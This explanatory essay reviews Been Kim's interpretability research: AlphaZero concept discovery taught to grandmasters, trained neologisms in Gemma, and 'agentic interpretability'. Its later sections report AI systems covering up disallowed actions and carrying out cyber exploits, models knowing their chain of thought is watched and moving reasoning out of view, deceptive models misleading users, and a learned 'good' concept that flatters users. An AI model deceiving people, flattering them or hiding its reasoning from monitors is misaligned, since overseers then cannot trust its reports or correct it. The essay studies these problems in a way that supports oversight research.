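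The argument is strongest for surprises, because people can hardly prepare for behaviour that rests on a concept they lack. It is weaker for jeong itself, where the obvious remedy is to teach the machine. Kim answered that people who know more can build machines that communicate better, which is plausible, but she offered no example. A machine could also represent jeong perfectly and give it no weight in its decisions. In the Stanford lecture Kim had gone further and called learning to converse with machines "a superset of solving AI safety", because finding out someone's true goal takes a real conversation. That would work only if the machine's side of the conversation were accurate.

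Two people in the workshop audience pressed her. One asked how anyone could invent concepts for machines without people falling back on simpler interpretations, as many do when they take a p-value to confirm a hypothesis. Kim said she had no answer. She mentioned trained statisticians who repeat the same intuitive errors, and argued for studying people as much as machines.

The other questioner pointed out that after people learn some of M, the rest may still include concepts that matter for safety. Kim agreed that M and H would never fully match. Even two Koreans in a room disagree, she said, and some machine concepts may be beyond human intelligence. She said the community would have to choose what to learn, and suggested hallucination, a model's confident false statements, as a next topic. But it is hard to choose the dangerous concepts before knowing what they are, and in studies she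 co-wrote, explanations had done badly at finding unknown flaws.

The same person had asked why she did not restrict M instead of expanding H. Kim took this as a question about learning all of M and replied that M was too big. The question about restricting M deserved an answer, because her own concept bottleneck models are an attempt to do that. A restricted AlphaGo might never have played move 37, so the choice between restricting M and expanding H depends on how much one values the machine's discoveries compared with the ability to check it.

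### How to find a concept without a name

Kim's evidence that people can learn from M minus H comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), which Kim co-wrote, found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Lisa Schut, a doctoral student at Oxford and a former professional chess player, led the next study, which looked for concepts that human players lack. It was published as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

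AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The search ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations at some layer after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of a rejected line. The researchers look for a vector $v$ that solves

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

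The condition requires the concept to be at least as present in the preferred line as in the rejected one at every step. The quantity $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero. A working version also needs a minimum gap between the two sides, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition.

In an invented example, a layer has three activations. Subtracting the rejected line's activations from the preferred line's gives (2, 0, −1) after one move and (2, −1, 0) after two. If the concept vector's dot product with each difference must be at least 1, the smallest vector is (0.5, 0, 0), so the concept is whatever the first activation tracks.

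The researchers reverse the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. They ignore pairs of lines that the search rates about equally. They also add rejected lines that branch off later, so fewer vectors fit by accident. The examples of a concept come from AlphaZero's choices, whereas in TCAV a person supplies them.

Most vectors found this way are useless or familiar. To find promising positions, the team compared two versions of AlphaZero 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and kept the positions where the two disagreed on the best move. Candidate concepts from those positions then had to pass two filters.

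The first filter is teachability. The researchers collect positions that fit the concept and take an early version of AlphaZero, the student, that picks the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They train the student to imitate the final version on some of the positions and test it on the rest. The concept passes if the student learns to find the right moves. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

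The second filter is novelty. The team ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted from each set a list of basic directions in the activations, $u_i^h$ for the humans and $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from $k$ directions of either kind:

$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\rVert^2$$

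A positive value means the human directions leave a larger error. The team kept a concept only if the value was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. Kim said Schut also went through them by hand to make sure they weren't silly.

At one late layer of AlphaZero's network, its own games spanned 8,269 independent directions and human games 7,857. Schut and colleagues treat this gap as a sign that M minus H, the set of machine-only concepts, exists in chess. But the human figure only shows how AlphaZero's network represents human games, and grandmasters may understand ideas they rarely get to play. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found better evidence in a different chess program. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, they detected human concepts in the program's early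 layers with up to 85% accuracy, but with only 50–65% in the deeper layers that make it strong.

### Four grandmasters

Kim said in the Stanford lecture that Magnus Carlsen had agreed to be taught. The acknowledgements of the 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, list four other players, each of whom has held a world title of some kind: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

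In the test, each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
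| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

One of the puzzles shows the difficulty they faced. Early in a game, a grandmaster playing White moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The only apparent difference was the position of that pawn. A few moves later, AlphaZero let Black take its queen in return for a knight and a bishop. On the usual scale that is nine points for six, and human players normally make this trade only for an immediate gain. Here White got a lasting advantage, because the pawn on h6 had weakened the shelter around Black's king. Without that pawn move, White would have had a lost position.

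The grandmaster who trained on this concept solved none of four puzzles before training and two of four afterward. The players called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "not natural", and could follow them in hindsight. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it considers such ideas relevant and how it combines them. They also admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The players learned the concept from examples, without a word for it, so the study didn't need the language Kim had called for in 2022. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *Position*, propose new words to fill that gap.

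### How much did the players learn?

All four players improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, there would still have been a one in sixteen chance of all four improving. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small, because those changes, which add up to a gain of 11 puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the concepts. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero. It is probably still real, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported standard error implies.

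The bigger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions and then took the same final test. The four players may have learned only that AlphaZero tends to play quiet, odd-looking moves, and searched for those. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but reply that players at this level look for non-obvious moves anyway. Kim called the gains remarkable because coaches can spend months teaching such players one new thing. But that difficulty could equally be a reason to suspect that the players had learned something simpler than a new concept.

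The test on AI students did have a control, and its results add to the doubt. Students trained on a concept's positions did better than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, even when the test itself consisted of random positions. The selected positions seem to be good chess lessons in general, and the same may have been true for the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues call the human test a proof of concept and ask for a larger one. In the Stanford lecture, Kim had said it would be "a big win" if Carlsen could digest three of 10,000 superhuman concepts. The study may have met that standard, but we can't tell without a control group.

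### From chess to medicine

In the workshop talk, Kim gave reasons to doubt that anyone could learn from M minus H. It is hard to know whether a machine is superhuman, whom it should teach, and whether the pupil has learned anything true. Good doctors, for example, disagree. She chose chess because it avoids these problems. Games have winners, ratings identify the best players, and puzzles test whether a player has learned the move. Her success in chess therefore offers little guidance for fields without those advantages. The method also depends on the lines of play that AlphaZero rejected, and a network that labels a scan produces nothing equivalent.

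The two filters would be risky in a hospital because a worthless signal could pass both, and a doctor who trusted the machine might learn it. Suppose a network has learned to recognise a disease from the tag that one hospital prints on its X-rays. A second network could learn this quickly, so it is teachable. Doctors don't diagnose from tags, so it may well count as novel. In chess, a worthless concept would lose games, so self-play would tend to weed it out. But even in chess the protection is incomplete. In the Stanford lecture, Kim said that Schut could beat AlphaZero "pretty easily" with moves unlike those it had trained on.

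Medicine would need a substitute for the final score of a chess game, such as whether the new concept predicts the outcomes of patients at hospitals that had no part in the training, but many diagnoses take years to confirm. Some sciences already have a substitute. Biologists, for example, can compare a predicted protein structure with a measured one, which would test a machine's concept for predicting structures nearly as strictly as a chess game would.

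## The 2025 proposals: new words and models that explain themselves

The grandmasters could learn only from AlphaZero's moves, but a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, can also answer questions about what it is doing. In 2025 Kim and colleagues made two proposals that rely on this ability. One is to give people and models new words for ideas they don't share, and the other is to have models teach people about the models.

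### Why invent words?

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from Kim's premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. It treats interpretability as a communication problem and proposes addressing it with neologisms, new words for concepts that existing words don't capture.

One of their reasons is that familiar words mislead. In 2017 OpenAI described a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call the unit's concept $\text{sentiment}_M$, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. The new name is an easy precaution against confirmation bias, but researchers still have to find the differences.

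Another reason is that words that survive in a language tend to be neither too detailed nor too vague. A full record of a network's calculations is exact but explains almost nothing, while a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a better position" is too vague for anyone to know when to trust the program. People can also combine words, as they do with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

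Hewitt and colleagues disagree with people who expect larger models to end up with human concepts. They argue that the gap will grow, because models that outperform people will have more concepts that people lack. The paper also responds to those who want a complete map of a model's internal parts. Biologists have such a map for the nerve cells of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and it has not been enough to understand the animal.

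They have more trouble answering the view that existing words are enough. They concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept at length, but argue that this would be as cumbersome as describing a house every time one wanted to mention it. This is a good argument that new words would be convenient, but it doesn't support the "can't" in the title, because people can understand an idea that takes a paragraph to explain.

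### How to train a word into a model

A language model looks up each word, or piece of a word, in a table of embeddings, which are lists of numbers. To add a word $c$, the researchers add one entry to the table, start it as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding, and train only that entry.

Each training example has a question followed by a request such as "Give me a $c$ answer". It comes with a chosen response $y^+$, which shows the concept, and a rejected response $y^-$, which is typical of the model's usual behaviour. If $x$ is the whole prompt and $E_c$ the new embedding, training looks for

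$$\min_{E_c} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \big[ \mathcal{L}(x, y^+, y^-) \big]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the chosen response becomes more probable compared with the rejected one and with its own probability before training. Nobody gives the model a definition of the new word. When a prompt doesn't contain the word, the model behaves exactly as it did before training.

In the first paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained words for two human concepts, the length of a response and the variety among responses. A third word, $\text{good}_M$, stood for the model's own concept of a good answer. According to Conor Griffin's joint interview with Kim and Neel Nanda for AI Policy Perspectives, *Explaining AI explainability* (2025), this word produced answers that are effusive and detailed and often avoid challenging the user's premise. Developers would want to know about this tendency, which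 can be described in plain English.

### What the new words did

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, a follow-up that Kim co-wrote, tested the method on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. For each of seven concepts, they trained a word on 2,100 examples and tried it on 100 new questions. They scored it by how much of the gap it closed between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples:

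$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the new word} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{usual score}}$$

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, so answers averaged about two sentences.

The researchers then asked Gemma what each new word meant, a method they call self-verbalization. They asked it twelve questions and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the answers into one instruction. They also asked Gemma for one-word synonyms. To check the instruction and the synonyms, they substituted each for the new word in the prompt and measured the effect again.

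| Concept | New word | English description | Best synonym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions did nearly as well as the trained words, which favours the view that existing vocabulary is enough. But all seven concepts were human ones, so English would probably have words for them.

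The test also measures a description's effect, and a description can have a strong effect without being accurate. The one for "wrong answer" included an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. This produced answers that were more wrong than the training examples, but it hardly describes those examples. The descriptions may not be entirely Gemma's own account either. Gemma used "like" more often while it answered the questionnaire, and the researchers suspect that Gemini picked up on this habit when it wrote the summary.

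In an early, informal trial, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the single-sentence word, and the list included "lack". When they then asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Both models apparently treat "lack" as a request for brevity, a meaning English speakers would not expect. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

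Some of the other odd synonyms may come from the embeddings that the new words started with. The "short answer" word started from the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Gemma seems to have been describing what remained of the old embedding, and the synonyms show little effect of training. "Accurate" also wasn't a neutral starting point, since it closed 27% of the gap for short answers on its own. This doesn't explain "lack", which has no obvious link to either starting word.

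Only one concept in the follow-up, "likely", comes close to the kind Kim most wants people to learn. A response counted as "likely" if a stronger Gemini model gave it a clearly higher probability than a reference answer, a property few people could recognise by reading. The researchers trained this word together with words for short answers and for answers with many numbers. They compared the trained words with prompts that contained five examples of the desired response.

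| Request | Five examples in the prompt | Trained words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Many numbers | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Likely | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| All three at once | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The scores are success rates, and the last row is the harmonic mean of three rates, which drops sharply if any of them is low. Examples worked better for short answers, while training more than doubled the success rate for "likely". This is the best evidence so far that a new word can convey something that is hard to convey otherwise. But the concept passed from one model to another, and no person learned it. Stronger models may also have less need for such training. In a separate test with ten examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned the simpler concepts quite well, while Gemma did far worse.

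### A model as a teacher

In June 2025, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues proposed in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a language model take an active part in explaining itself. In agentic interpretability, the model builds a picture of the user over a conversation and uses it to help the user understand the model. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, which examine a network's internals while the network stays passive. Mechanistic interpretability, the search for the internal causes of a model's outputs, is one such method.

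Kim and colleagues compare the model to a good teacher, who finds out what a student already knows and volunteers help where the student is confused. Without information about the user, a model must guess what to explain or explain everything, and the user has to keep repeating, for example, that they know no string theory. Kim and colleagues also draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. They imagine a talking version of AlphaZero that might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, then set puzzles on a new concept called "super_chess_37" and take questions.

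The student in turn forms a picture of the machine, and Kim and colleagues value this understanding for its own sake. Most earlier work treated an explanation as a way to do something else, such as fix a fault or decide whether to trust a model.

The comparison is imperfect because a teacher has to know the subject. Here the subject is the model itself, and it isn't clear how accurately a model can describe its own workings. In the follow-up on new words, Gemma described its "wrong answer" word as producing replies without "complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although nobody had trained it on such a description. That result is somewhat encouraging, but the word had a single, obvious effect, and an account of why a model turned down a loan would be much harder to confirm.

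Kim and colleagues admit that the approach is hard to evaluate. The person's replies shape the explanation, which they call "human-entangled-in-the-loop", so two people rarely get the same lesson and researchers can't easily repeat an experiment. Kim's team suggests that other language models could sometimes stand in for the human students, but that tests with a practical goal, such as faster debugging, remain essential. The "lack" result is a reason to be careful with stand-ins, because Gemma and Gemini shared a meaning for the word that people don't. A lesson that makes sense to a model might therefore confuse a person.

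Unlike a saliency map, a conversation also leaves nothing that several people can examine together. Kim and colleagues answer that the model can write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. The summary would help people compare what they learned, but it would probably repeat any error in the lesson.

### A teacher that lies

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a deceptive model could mislead its student. They also say the method gives up completeness for interactivity, so it may miss important behaviour. For high-stakes work, such as auditing a model for hidden goals, they think inspective methods may be better.

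They argued for going ahead anyway partly because most advanced models in mid-2025 did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and people could use that period to catch up. The period may have been short. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of current work at the AI company Anthropic, reports that Claude and other systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and attempted to cover up disallowed actions.

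Kim and colleagues suggest "open-model surgery" as one way to deal with a model that might be lying. Researchers would talk to the model while changing its insides, for example by cutting a connection or amplifying an activation, and ask it to explain what changed. Surgeons do something similar when they keep a patient awake during a brain operation. A lying model would have to keep its story consistent with evidence the researchers could see.

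The idea is worth trying, but the results would be hard to interpret. An honest model without accurate information about its own workings would also contradict the evidence, so a mismatch would not prove deceit. To tell the two apart, researchers would first need to test the procedure on honest models and on models they had trained to lie.

A model's picture of its user could also help it deceive them, just as a teacher who knows exactly what a student misunderstands also knows which false explanation the student will accept. Kim and colleagues note that this picture can affect the model's behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. Companies will probably build models that keep track of their users whatever interpretability researchers do, which makes it more urgent to measure whether this leads to more deception.

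### Would understanding keep people in charge?

Kim and colleagues worry that AI will advance faster than people's understanding of it, especially among lay people. They hope that better understanding will stop people from simply leaving decisions to machines. *Explaining AI explainability* illustrates the danger with a factory owner who hires a brilliant employee. She ends up running every critical operation, and when she makes an unreasonable demand, the owner has to give in.

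But the owner may have seen this coming. It was cheaper each year to let her take on more, and an owner who insisted on learning the work might have lost out to a competitor who didn't. If so, incentives are the cause, and explaining the machine clearly doesn't change them. Better explanations could still help somewhat by making it cheaper to keep a person involved, but that is unlikely to be enough where a business run entirely by AI remains much cheaper.

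### Kim and Nanda

Griffin's interview appeared on 23 October 2025. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the paper on agentic interpretability. Both want people without technical training to be able to deal with AI systems and have some idea of what the systems are doing.

Nanda is mainly concerned with future systems that might deceive the people who oversee them. *Neel Nanda*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, lists detecting deception first among the uses of his work. Kim is more concerned with the gap between what machines know and what people know. Nanda's tools therefore have to work on a model that resists them, while Kim's can use a model's help. These aims are compatible, but evidence that a method serves one is little evidence that it serves the other.

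In the interview Nanda also defends simple tools. Hopes had been high for sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a model's activations into separate, meaningful concepts. But on one task, spotting harmful intent, they did much worse than linear probes, the decades-old kind of classifier that TCAV uses to find its concept vectors. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that probes are "really simple, really boring" and actually work.

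### Written reasoning as explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. Kim is cautious about treating this as an explanation. In her view, machines think very differently from people, so one shouldn't assume that they express their thinking in human language as a person would. For example, a reader who saw the word "lack" in a model's reasoning would have no reason to suspect that it could mean "keep it short".

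The argument for reading the text anyway is that a model needs somewhere to keep track of the many steps in a complicated plan. A model planning something harmful would then have to write the plan where people could see it. This works only as long as the model can't plan without the text and doesn't disguise what it writes. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that models know somebody is probably monitoring their chain of thought.

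The first condition is getting weaker. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's researchers and others increasingly worry that reading a model's outputs and reasoning will catch fewer problems as more of the thinking happens internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

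Kim worries that the words may not mean what they seem to mean, and Lindsey worries that the model may never put the important part into words. Agentic interpretability is vulnerable to both problems because a conversation gives the user only what the model says. Probes and other tools that read the activations avoid the second problem but not the first, because people still have to name what the tools find.

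### Two laboratories change their priorities

By then, Nanda's team had given up on a complete account of how models work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced on 1 December that over the past year the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda argued for testing methods on measurable tasks that connect to a concrete safety goal. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, where adjusting the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

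Anthropic described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. According to Lindsey, it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science. Much of this work involves trying to find out what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. In early 2025 Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had asked why, if researchers had already found high-level concepts of safety inside models, the safety-training teams at the leading laboratories weren't using them. Anthropic's researchers now use interpretability to investigate misbehavior, which is a different task from safety training.

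Both changes resemble the aim Kim described to Quanta Magazine in 2019, to understand just enough about a model to use it safely. How much is enough depends on who needs to understand the model. Kim had in mind a doctor using a finished model built by someone else. The laboratories' researchers build the models themselves and want to catch behaviour that a model may be hiding, which can take far more detail than a doctor would need.

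Kim's own aims had meanwhile broadened. The agentic interpretability paper counts it as a gain if a conversation gives a lay person a better understanding of the machine, even if it changes nothing else. A team that wants safety results within 18 months would have little reason to fund research with that aim.
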